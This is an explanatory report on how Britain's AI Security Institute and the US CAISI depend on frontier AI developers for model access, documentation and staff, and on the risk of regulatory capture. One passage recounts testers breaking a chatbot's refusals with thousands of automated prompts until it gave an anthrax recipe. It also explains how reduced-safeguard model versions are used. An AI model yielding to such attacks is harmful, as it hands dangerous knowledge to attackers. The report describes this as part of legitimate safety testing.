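# How government AI testing institutes depend on the companies they test

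## The two government institutes and what they depend on

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two governments announced them in November 2023. The models come from a few companies known as frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Neither institute has a legal right to see a model before its release. A developer gives the institutes access under a voluntary memorandum, which it can narrow or leave without legal penalty. The companies' own staff also have much of the expertise the testers need.

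Regulatory capture is the steady shift of a public body's work from the public interest towards the interest of the industry it oversees. AISI and CAISI do not regulate anyone, so the concern is slightly different. Their testers may know only what the companies choose to show them, or may come to see the risks as the companies do. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported critics' concern that the institutes' close and productive relations with industry might affect their impartiality. Both institutes also answer to governments, which can redirect their work or stop them publishing it. This political control is a separate issue, because a government's suppression of a report is not in itself evidence that industry has captured the people who wrote it.

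### The UK institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November, when the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Rishi Sunak's government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its mission, according to its founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff were to test advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

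DSIT argued for state testing because developers tested their own models to no common standard, and nobody outside could check the results. Some tests also draw on secret knowledge that only governments hold, such as knowledge about weapons. But DSIT did not make the institute a regulator. The institute does not certify any system as safe and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions", so a developer may release a model even after a bad report from AISI.

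In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. He set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, "open or closed". He kept in its remit the older concern that harm could come from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them.

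In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, though the institute's own website still described it as part of DSIT. AISI now has direct access to the prime minister. On 30 November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which had briefed him on the growing risks. AISI's legal position did not change. In 10 Downing Street's press release about his appearance before MPs that day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

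### The US centre

The US AI Safety Institute started smaller. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and Araujo and colleagues estimate that it had around a dozen staff and $10 million in 2024. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the renamed body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. Most sources call it CAISI.

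The 2025 change affected more than the centre's name. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: the spread of AI through the US economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. Safety is not among the headings, but testing has continued, and the administration has asked Congress to pay for more of it. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), says the money would fund CAISI to lead US testing of commercial systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and to analyse leading Chinese models. The stated aim of the larger programme is American "technological and marketplace dominance".

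CAISI cannot license a model or block its release either. Transformer, an AI policy publication, noted in its July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre, and that no statute sets out its responsibilities. H.R. 9363, a bill that would set them out, passed the House science committee unanimously in the summer of 2026. Other US officials can stop a model, and they do not have to consult CAISI, which has the technical evidence. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

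### Budgets and staff

Published comparisons of the two budgets disagree. In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK budget. Transformer had reported in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. Both figures are defensible, and they differ mostly because they count US funding differently.

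The UK figure is fairly firm. The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. CAISI's direct appropriation is $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is drawing over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. The total is about $15 million, which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also gives as CAISI's operating budget. NIST's budget officials start from $11.0 million instead.

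| What counts as CAISI's budget | Amount | AISI's £66 million as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation (ABC News, FedScoop) | $10 million | 8.8 |
| Baseline for the 2027 request (Gates and Szakal) | $11.0 million | 8.0 |
| Appropriation plus half the two-year loan (Transformer, IFP) | $15 million | 5.9 |

The appropriation better reflects what Congress has committed, since the loan runs out, but the larger figure is a better guide to what the centre can spend this year. Neither figure captures the whole difference between the two institutes, because AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing.

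*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express, implies a much larger ratio. It compares £360 million (about $480 million) of British government backing with the roughly $10 million that CAISI would get in one year. The £360 million cannot be an annual budget if AISI receives £66 million a year, so the two figures do not give a ratio of annual funding.

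Both budgets may soon rise. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October, which the table leaves out. The administration has requested $28.0 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2027, and H.R. 9363 would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a House hearing that CAISI needed closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that it needs at least $84 million, about what AISI already has.

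Only approximate head counts are available. AISI's website lists over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, while the New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in all. For CAISI, the only figure is Transformer's comparison, which puts AISI at more than three times CAISI's size. That would mean CAISI has something like 30 people. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, one CAISI director lasted days in April 2026 and another resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director since then.

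### How a pre-deployment test runs

Pre-deployment access is permission to test a model before its developer releases it. Such a test has five steps, and the developer's cooperation matters at nearly all of them.

Each institute first needs an agreement with the company whose models it tests. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that have agreed to share models with AISI before deployment (a Google-sponsored fellow wrote the piece). CAISI has had agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, among others. These agreements set expectations about access, confidentiality and the sharing of results, but no court will compel a company to honour their spirit.

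Next the developer delivers a version of the model. It need not hand over a copy. It can keep the model on its own computers and give the testers an account through which to send questions and receive answers. How much the testers can see then depends on the level of access:

- **Black-box access** covers the model's outputs only. The testers are in much the same position as a customer, though perhaps with higher limits on use.
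- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information. A developer might reveal how its filters work, for example, or show the reasoning text that it hides from ordinary users.
- **White-box access** extends to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and to its inner workings. Testers can then examine the computation behind an answer, or retrain the model to see what it does with its restraints removed.

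Testers also depend on the developer's choice of whether to give them a model with its full safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block certain questions or answers. If a protected model refuses to tell testers how to culture a pathogen, they learn something about the safeguard but almost nothing about the model's knowledge of pathogens. To measure that knowledge, they need a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with its refusals or filters weakened, but to judge the safeguards they need the version the public will get. A developer that supplies only one version determines which of the two the institute can test.

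The testing window is the time between a model's delivery and its release. The developer controls its length, because it decides when to share the model and when to put it on sale. Testing can be laborious. The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused at first, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. A short window leaves less time for such attacks, so their failure is weak evidence that a safeguard holds.

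After testing, the UK institute reports its findings to the developer and to government, including national security agencies. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that simulates attacks, told the New York Times that the companies try to fix what his team finds and "report something back to us". The institute's role at that point is advisory. In a March 2026 parliamentary answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute measures capabilities and recommends "risk mitigations".

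Publication is the last step, and it may not happen. An institute can publish its own evaluation or pool results from many models, as AISI did in the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The findings may also appear in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, risks and tests. Transformer noted that the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI. The comparison is suggestive but a poor measure of the institutes' work, because the developer writes the card and chooses what goes into it. CAISI stopped publishing its own model assessments in June 2026 on the administration's orders, so outsiders currently have little besides system cards by which to judge it.

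### What the developers supply

Some of what the institutes need comes from the state. Governments pay their staff and buy or lend their computing power, and the secret knowledge behind a weapons test belongs to the security services. That last item gives developers a reason of their own to cooperate, since they cannot run such a test alone. But the institutes get three things from the developers:

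- **Models.** Building a frontier model costs far more than either institute's budget, and even a government that built one would learn about its own model and not about the one a company is about to release.
- **Documentation.** Only the developer has the records of how it trained a model, what safeguards it added and what its own tests found, and testers cannot reconstruct most of that from the model's answers.
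- **Trained people.** Experience of building and testing frontier systems accumulates mainly inside the companies, which pay far more than a government can.

Britain's DSIT wrote in 2023 that AISI's research would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", and it was seeking to extend to the institute the early access that companies had promised the taskforce. Other public bodies are now coming to depend on the companies too. The October 2026 package that gave AISI its extra £120 million also created an AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

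On documentation, DSIT described "large insight gaps" between industry, governments, academia and the public, and hoped that AISI could become a trusted intermediary. AISI has to rely on trust because it has no statutory access power, which is a legal right to demand a model or documents, backed by penalties. Without that power, testers who suspect that a developer has left something out can ask for it and, if their government allows them to publish, say publicly that they did not get it.

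Officials discuss the institutes' dependence on companies for staff more openly than any other kind. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted an organisation able to recruit them for "tours of duty". AISI tells potential recruits that its senior staff include alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and under DSIT's 2023 plan, companies would also lend staff to the institute. Former laboratory staff are probably best able to notice when a developer's account of its model is incomplete, but they have also learned what counts as a normal risk from the companies whose models they now test.

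## What capture through information and shared outlook means

The theory of regulatory capture began with regulators that could grant valuable favours. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, in general, "acquired by the industry" it covers and works mainly for that industry's benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a rule favouring a few firms brings each of them a large gain but spreads its cost thinly over the public. The firms therefore have good reason to organise and lobby, and hardly anyone else has much reason to resist. Stigler was thinking mostly of rules that restrict entry to a trade or keep its prices high, which established firms often want.

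AISI and CAISI cannot grant favours of that kind. A developer might still want a mild report from them, or no report at all, or a government that believes it already has the problem under control. Two later branches of the theory deal with this sort of influence. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, described how firms can control a decision through the information that reaches officials. James Kwak, who wrote about financial regulation, described how officials can come to share an industry's outlook without anyone pressuring them.

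### Information capture

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, was writing about US federal agencies. When an agency makes a rule, it usually publishes a proposal, invites written comments from anyone who cares to send them, and has to consider those comments before it decides. Her mechanism has five steps:

1. Nothing in administrative law limits how much information a participant can send in, or requires anyone to sort it. This is the "filter failure" of her title.
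2. The legal duties that are supposed to keep decisions open then reward volume. The agency has to deal with whatever arrives, so a participant is safer sending too much than too little.
3. The file gets longer and more technical. Companies can pay people to write and read it, and most public-interest groups can't.
4. Groups that can't keep up drop out or raise fewer points, and the agency spends its time on the companies' questions, in the companies' terms.
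5. The companies end up with control over the decision because of what it costs to process the information. They don't need to bribe or deceive anyone.

AISI and CAISI mostly have the opposite problem, too little information. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists fifteen channels of industry influence and separates the two problems. It calls Wagner's flood "information overload" and uses "information management" for cases where companies share information selectively, withhold it, control access to it or give officials a misleading version. A developer that gives an institute only the protected version of a model, or withholds its own test results, is managing information in this sense, whatever its reasons.

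Some of Wagner's account still applies, because the institute has to do the work of checking whatever a developer sends. Overload could also happen on a small scale during a test. If a developer sent several hundred pages of its own results two days before release, the testers would have to choose between reading those results and attacking the model.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for Wagner's mechanism in AI policy and found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. The study counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. At equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often.

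That is good evidence about public comments, although a count of citations would miss a company that overwhelms an agency with unsourced engineering detail. It is much weaker evidence about the institutes. Anyone can read and answer a public comment, but a developer's exchanges with AISI or CAISI are mostly confidential, so no university or rival firm is there to point out what the developer leaves out.

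### Cognitive capture

Kwak's own term is cultural capture. He gives three reasons why an official might favour an industry's position, and Wei and colleagues take their definitions from him:

- **Identity.** Officials are more likely to adopt a position when they see the people advancing it as members of their own group.
- **Status.** They are more likely to adopt it from people whom they regard as their social, economic or intellectual superiors.
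- **Relationships.** They are more likely to adopt it from people in their own social networks.

Each of these could plausibly influence a government tester. An AISI researcher may think of herself as an AI safety researcher first and a civil servant second, and so regard a safety researcher at Anthropic as a colleague. She may assume that the people who built a model understand it better than she does, and she may have shared an office with some of them. She could be influenced in these ways and still sincerely believe that she is serving the public, which makes cognitive capture harder to detect than a bribe, even for her.

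Testers often agree with developers because they have learned from them, which makes this kind of capture hard to identify. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and a tester who changes her mind after seeing a developer's evidence has done her job properly. Kwak's three reasons matter because they give a view extra weight regardless of the evidence. For any particular judgment, it helps to ask whether the official would have accepted the same argument from a stranger with no connection to the industry. Outsiders can rarely answer that directly, but they can sometimes check whether an institute's view changed after new evidence or only after more contact with the developer.

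Cognitive capture also affects what information an institute requests. Testers who share a developer's view of which risks are serious will not ask for documents about other risks. They will then see the gaps in their knowledge as a sensible choice of priorities.

### What it takes to prove capture

People allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* with the historian David Moss, proposed a demanding standard of proof. Under it, anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for a critic to dispute. They also have to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and acted on that intention effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

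A decision an industry likes is therefore not proof of capture. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter for this point when they discuss public comments. Wei and colleagues adapt his work into a shorter definition, in which capture requires both a policy outcome against the public interest and industry influence that produced it. This definition excludes bad policies that no company sought and successful lobbying for policies that turn out to be good for the public.

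Carpenter's standard assumes a regulator with policies to shift, so it needs some adjustment for AISI and CAISI, which produce findings, recommendations and testing methods, and can also stay silent. The public-interest part is fairly easy to apply to the UK's AISI because its founding document supplies a benchmark. If AISI's purpose is to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI, it fails the public when it knows about a serious danger and nobody in a position to act hears of it. CAISI's published priorities, however, include American market dominance as well as security, so a mild report on an American model might be consistent with what its government wants from it.

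A shift is harder to show, because outsiders usually see only the final text. The best evidence would be a comparison of two accounts of the same model, such as an early draft and the published report, or an institute's account and one from an independent tester with similar access.

Intention and causation are the hardest parts of capture to establish. A developer might send an institute only a protected model because it is worried about leaks, and the institute would know as little as if the developer had meant to hide something. Under Carpenter's standard, only deliberate hiding could count as capture. The same requirement separates political control from capture, so the administration's order that halted CAISI's public assessments would be evidence of capture only if companies had sought it. Cognitive capture fits the standard badly because an industry can benefit from a shared outlook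 that it did nothing to create. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that cognitive capture is less clear-cut than other channels for roughly this reason.

A case can therefore matter even when capture has not been proven. If an institute knows only what a company has told it, its report deserves less confidence, whether or not anyone intended that dependence.

### What AI policy experts reported

The most direct study of capture in AI policy is by Wei and colleagues, who held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and civil society. Most were in the United States, three were experts on EU policy and one worked at a British think tank. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence, invited them to add others,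 and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy at the time.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and public hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence over researchers who then advise officials | 10 |
| Information management | Selective sharing or withholding of information | 9 |
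| Status | Deference to industry's expertise or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over journalists and their coverage | 7 |

Several of the interviewees' examples bear on the institutes. The British expert said that companies hold workshops for policymakers that frame certain AI harms as the important ones. Others worried that voluntary schemes such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to a model's measured abilities, would set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical detail, where officials have to dispute the industry's numbers on the industry's terms. Most of a testing institute's work is technical detail. The only example of information overload concerned NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which had received many industry comments on its framework for managing AI risk.

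Most interviewees did not think that US AI policy was already captured, though many were concerned about how much influence industry had. No one suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. That is some evidence against cognitive capture, but it is weak evidence about the institutes, because both were about three months old at the time and the interviewees were mostly talking about Congress and other policymakers, whose staff do not generally come from AI laboratories. The number of interviewees who named a channel also doesn't measure how strong that channel is. Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting after seeing it on a list, which means only that experts agree it happens.

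The later *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases in less depth. It identifies 27 patterns of capture and 249 cases of them in 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025. The count shows how widely journalists report industry influence over AI policy, but it does not meet Carpenter's standard, because a news report that a company pressed for something rarely establishes that the pressure changed the outcome. A study of news articles would also tend to miss the institutes, whose dealings with developers seldom become public.

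### Trading candour for access

An institute can know about a fault, consider it serious, and still describe it mildly because it wants access to the next model. A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose an institute has found something embarrassing in a model and can publish either a harsh report or a softened one. The numbers are invented, and their units stand for whatever the institute values.

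The harsh report is worth 3 more than the softened one, because the public learns more and other developers take the problem seriously. Continued access to the developer's models is worth 20, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by 0.2. The expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is more than the gain of 3, so the institute softens the report. If the developer could not take access away, the expected loss would be 0 and the institute would publish the harsh version.

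In general, the institute publishes in full only if G > p × A, where G is the gain from candour, p is the added risk of losing access and A is the value of access. If G is 3 and A is 20, a risk of 0.15 is enough to stop full publication. A developer therefore does not have to threaten the institute, which only has to suspect a risk that large. As models become more important, access to them becomes more valuable, so a smaller risk is enough. If access were worth 40, a risk of 0.075 would stop full publication.

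| Situation | Gain from candour | Added risk of losing access | Expected loss | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | 3 | 0.2 | 4 | Soften |
| Voluntary access, developer less likely to retaliate | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | Publish in full |
| Guaranteed access | 3 | 0 | 0 | Publish in full |
| Guaranteed access, testers share the developer's view | −1 | 0 | 0 | Soften |

Cognitive capture applies in the last row. If the testers have come to believe that the finding is alarmist and would mislead the public, they think candour does harm. A legal right to test models would address the fear of losing access, but an institute that had absorbed the industry's outlook would still write the same mild reports.

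The model's most important omission is that developers need credible testers. A favourable report from a government institute helps a company because outsiders believe the institute would have said so if the AI model were dangerous. Suppose that a harsh report harms a developer by 2 units through bad publicity, while walking away harms it by 5, because it loses the government's expertise on weapons and ministers ask why it left. The developer will accept the harsh report and stay. If the institute understands this, it has little reason to fear that the developer will leave, and p falls towards zero.

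An institute's credibility gives developers much of their reason to cooperate with it, which discourages retaliation. This check depends on outsiders being able to tell a softened report from a full one. If they can, an institute that softens its reports loses that credibility. If the underlying findings are confidential, the institute could soften its reports for years without anyone noticing, and the developer would keep the benefit of a government test at very little risk.

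The calculation also leaves out how other developers would react. Developers watch how an institute treats their competitors, so one harsh report could put access to several companies' models at risk. If the report also raised the chance of losing each of three other developers by 0.05, and access to each was worth 20, the expected loss would grow from 4 to 7. The calculation also leaves out some of the institute's options. An institute can tell the developer and the government everything and publish a milder account. The developer may then fix the flaw even though the public never learns how serious it was. The public would be poorly informed, but safety would not necessarily suffer.

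The calculation also treats the quality of the developer's information as fixed. In the formal model in Tai (2025), *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, that quality depends on who is asking. An outside party may produce better information for an agency than for political leaders because the agency's policy preferences differ from the leaders'. If that holds for AI, ministers could learn more about an AI model through a testing institute than by asking the developer directly, even if the institute passed on only part of what it knew.

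### Whether closeness to industry is a problem

One view is that closeness to companies matters much less for these institutes than for a regulator. Araujo and colleagues list the lack of regulatory powers as one of the first institutes' defining characteristics, and an institute that cannot approve a model cannot be talked into approving a bad one. Developers may be more open with testers who can't fine them, and testers who work closely with a company's engineers probably find more faults and get more of them fixed. Wei and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that some industry participation in policy is inevitable and often desirable, especially where it gives officials technical knowledge they lack.

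The argument holds up well for private advice between testers and engineers, where a company has a direct interest in hearing about its mistakes. It is weaker for the institutes' other work. Araujo and colleagues also describe setting standards as a core, prescriptive function of the institutes, through which they influence the practices of industry, government and society. A testing method that becomes the accepted way to show that a model is safe has consequences even if no law requires it. Governments also rely on the institutes' findings when deciding whether to act, so a softened finding can affect a decision that the institute has no power to make.

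The opposing view is that voluntary closeness to companies weakens both the institutes' findings and the demand for law. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes the second point by describing circular reasoning in how companies talk about safety testing. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, but they present the science of testing as too immature to support binding rules. They conclude that governments should focus on improving the science, and each improvement then makes the voluntary commitments look more dependable.

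Companies have made both halves of the argument to governments. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the immaturity of testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when writing about SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California. In 2023 OpenAI had urged the US government to put its effort into maturing the science of testing.

Yew and Judge argue that government institutes strengthen this circle by giving the tests official standing. The UK institute often does not publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Such an institute can end up persuading the public that the companies' own arrangements are good enough. Yew and Judge compare this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated and so had an incentive to rate those bonds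 highly.

The comparison with credit rating agencies is only partly fair. Governments fund AISI and CAISI, and nobody at either institute earns more when a developer is happy. But access to models gives developers some of the influence that fees gave banks over the rating agencies, because the institutes can't do their work without it. A developer can also give its model to whichever institute or private tester it expects to be most lenient, as a bank could with rating agencies.

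Yew and Judge show that companies used the state of the science as an argument against legislation, but not that legislators were persuaded or would have passed stronger laws without the institutes. They also say explicitly that they are not claiming the safety techniques are ineffective. An institute could also increase the demand for law by publishing a finding so worrying that legislators felt they had to respond. Whether institutes increase or reduce that demand overall probably depends on how much they publish. A government that says only that its experts have tested a model offers reassurance that nobody can check.

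Not everyone who fears capture wants more law. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules written specially for their products, and would rather rely on general law such as liability for harm. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Metcalf argues in a 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society* that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture by powerful companies, which can use safety rules for economic or political advantage. Legal powers would remove one source of dependence, the threat of losing access, but regulators with strong powers have been captured too.

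### Signs to look for

Outsiders can't see most of what passes between an institute and a developer, so evidence about capture has to come from what the institutes publish, what they test and how developers respond. Four signs would suggest that dependence on industry is affecting an institute's judgment, though each has other possible explanations.

| Sign | What would count as evidence | What else could explain it |
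|---|---|---|
| Softened or unpublished findings | The public account is milder than what the testers told the developer or the government, or than what other testers found in the same model | Secrecy about weapons, a security flaw that is not yet fixed, or an order from the institute's own government |
| Topics avoided | The institute does not test for a risk that is within its remit and awkward for a developer | Too few staff, or a minister who has narrowed the remit |
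| The developer's framing adopted | The institute takes over a developer's risk categories, thresholds or test conditions without checking them | The developer's measure is the best one available, or a shared measure makes models easier to compare |
| Access lost after criticism | A developer gives the institute a shorter test, a more restricted version or no model at all soon after a critical report | Export controls, a rushed release, or a company's worries about leaks |

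Timing and comparison can help separate these explanations. If an institute drops a topic the week after a minister's letter, that points to political control. If the topic was always in its remit and it tests one company's models for it but not another's, that is more suspicious. Open-weight models offer another comparison, because anyone can download and test them and their developers have no access to withdraw. If an institute is consistently blunter about these models, fear of losing access to other companies' models is one possible reason. However, many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the US government has its own reasons for wanting harsh reports on them.

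Loss of access after criticism would be the clearest sign that developers are willing to retaliate. Uninterrupted access proves little, because the developers may accept criticism or the institute may never have published anything they minded. A harsh public finding followed by normal access to the same developer's next model would be much better evidence of independence, because the institute would have risked its access and the developer would not have retaliated.

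## The 2023 promise of early access and the first joint tests

Developers offered the British government early access to their models five months before AISI existed. Rishi Sunak announced the offer in June 2023 at London Tech Week, an industry conference. According to New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind would let UK researchers see new models early for safety research. DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023) gives the wording of the promise as "early or priority access". This was loose enough that a company could arguably give priority access by offering researchers a generous account on a model already on sale.

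### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The Bletchley summit made the offer more formal but did not strengthen it. On 2 November 2023 leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government, as chair, published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that tests should take place before and after release, and had a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. The text does not commit any company to hand over a model.

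It also gave Britain a rather weak claim to test American models. Each government was to make sure outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in its own country, and to share the results with countries where those models would be deployed. Most of the companies were American, so on a plain reading the US would test most of the models and Britain would receive the findings. Another clause kept every government responsible for protecting its own citizens, but AISI depended on the companies' goodwill to test American models itself.

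Ministers described the outcome in stronger terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen Britain's "privileged access". The UK government (2023) announced in a press release the same day that countries and companies had agreed a "ground-breaking plan". Sunak also said the public would no longer have to rely on technology firms "marking their own homework", according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. The agreement was voluntary, according to the same article. Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be needed, but that it was time to move quickly without laws.

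AISI itself later went back to the cautious wording. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* states only that the companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, instead treats pre-release access in *Safety first?* (2024) as a commitment that Britain had secured from four companies before the summit.

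| Version of the promise | Companies | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak's announcement, June 2023 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | "Early or priority access" |
| Bletchley chair's statement, November 2023 | Ten, including Meta and Microsoft | Recognised the importance of collaborating on tests |
| Ada Lovelace Institute's account, May 2024 | Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic | Pre-release access for AISI |

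### The missing access of 2024

In 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers were not giving AISI early access to their models. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the story, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share their models with AISI before deployment, and only London-based Google DeepMind had shared its models. That May, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited the reporting as evidence that the voluntary agreements were "fraying", and added that AISI had asked for access and not received it.

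Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving AISI any time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told reporters that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". It can be difficult because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so testers who start early may examine something different from the final product, while those who start late have little time. But Google DeepMind had managed to give some access, so it was possible.

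Whether the companies broke their promise depends on which version of it is used. The charge is fairly strong against OpenAI and Anthropic, which were part of the June 2023 announcement. Meta was not, and the Ada Lovelace Institute did not list it among the companies that had made the commitment. Meta had only joined in the Bletchley statement, which did not oblige it to share anything. AISI did not lack testers at the time. Its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

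Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic let AISI test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model on 20 June 2024, and AISI shared its results with the US centre. However, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that AISI had received only the shallowest kind of access, since Anthropic would have advertised anything better. Anthropic's model card also described its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal. The post raised the concern that testers with shallow access might miss dangerous abilities that users, with far more time, would eventually find. The inference is plausible but unproven, because it rests on what Anthropic did not say.

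### The US agreements of August 2024

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, obtained clearer terms. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the centre to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". The centre would also research how to measure and reduce risks with the companies, and work with AISI to suggest safety improvements.

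Unlike the Bletchley statement, these agreements were specific about access and when it should come. NIST's announcement did not specify a minimum testing period or which version of a model the companies had to supply. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and CAISI renegotiated them in 2026.

When the companies signed, California's legislators were due to vote as soon as that week on a bill to regulate AI development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). The timing fits Yew and Judge's argument that voluntary testing weakens the demand for law, but it does not show that the bill prompted the agreements. NIST presented them as a continuation of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and of commitments the companies had already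 made to his administration.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published the results under their names at the time, US AISI and UK AISI.

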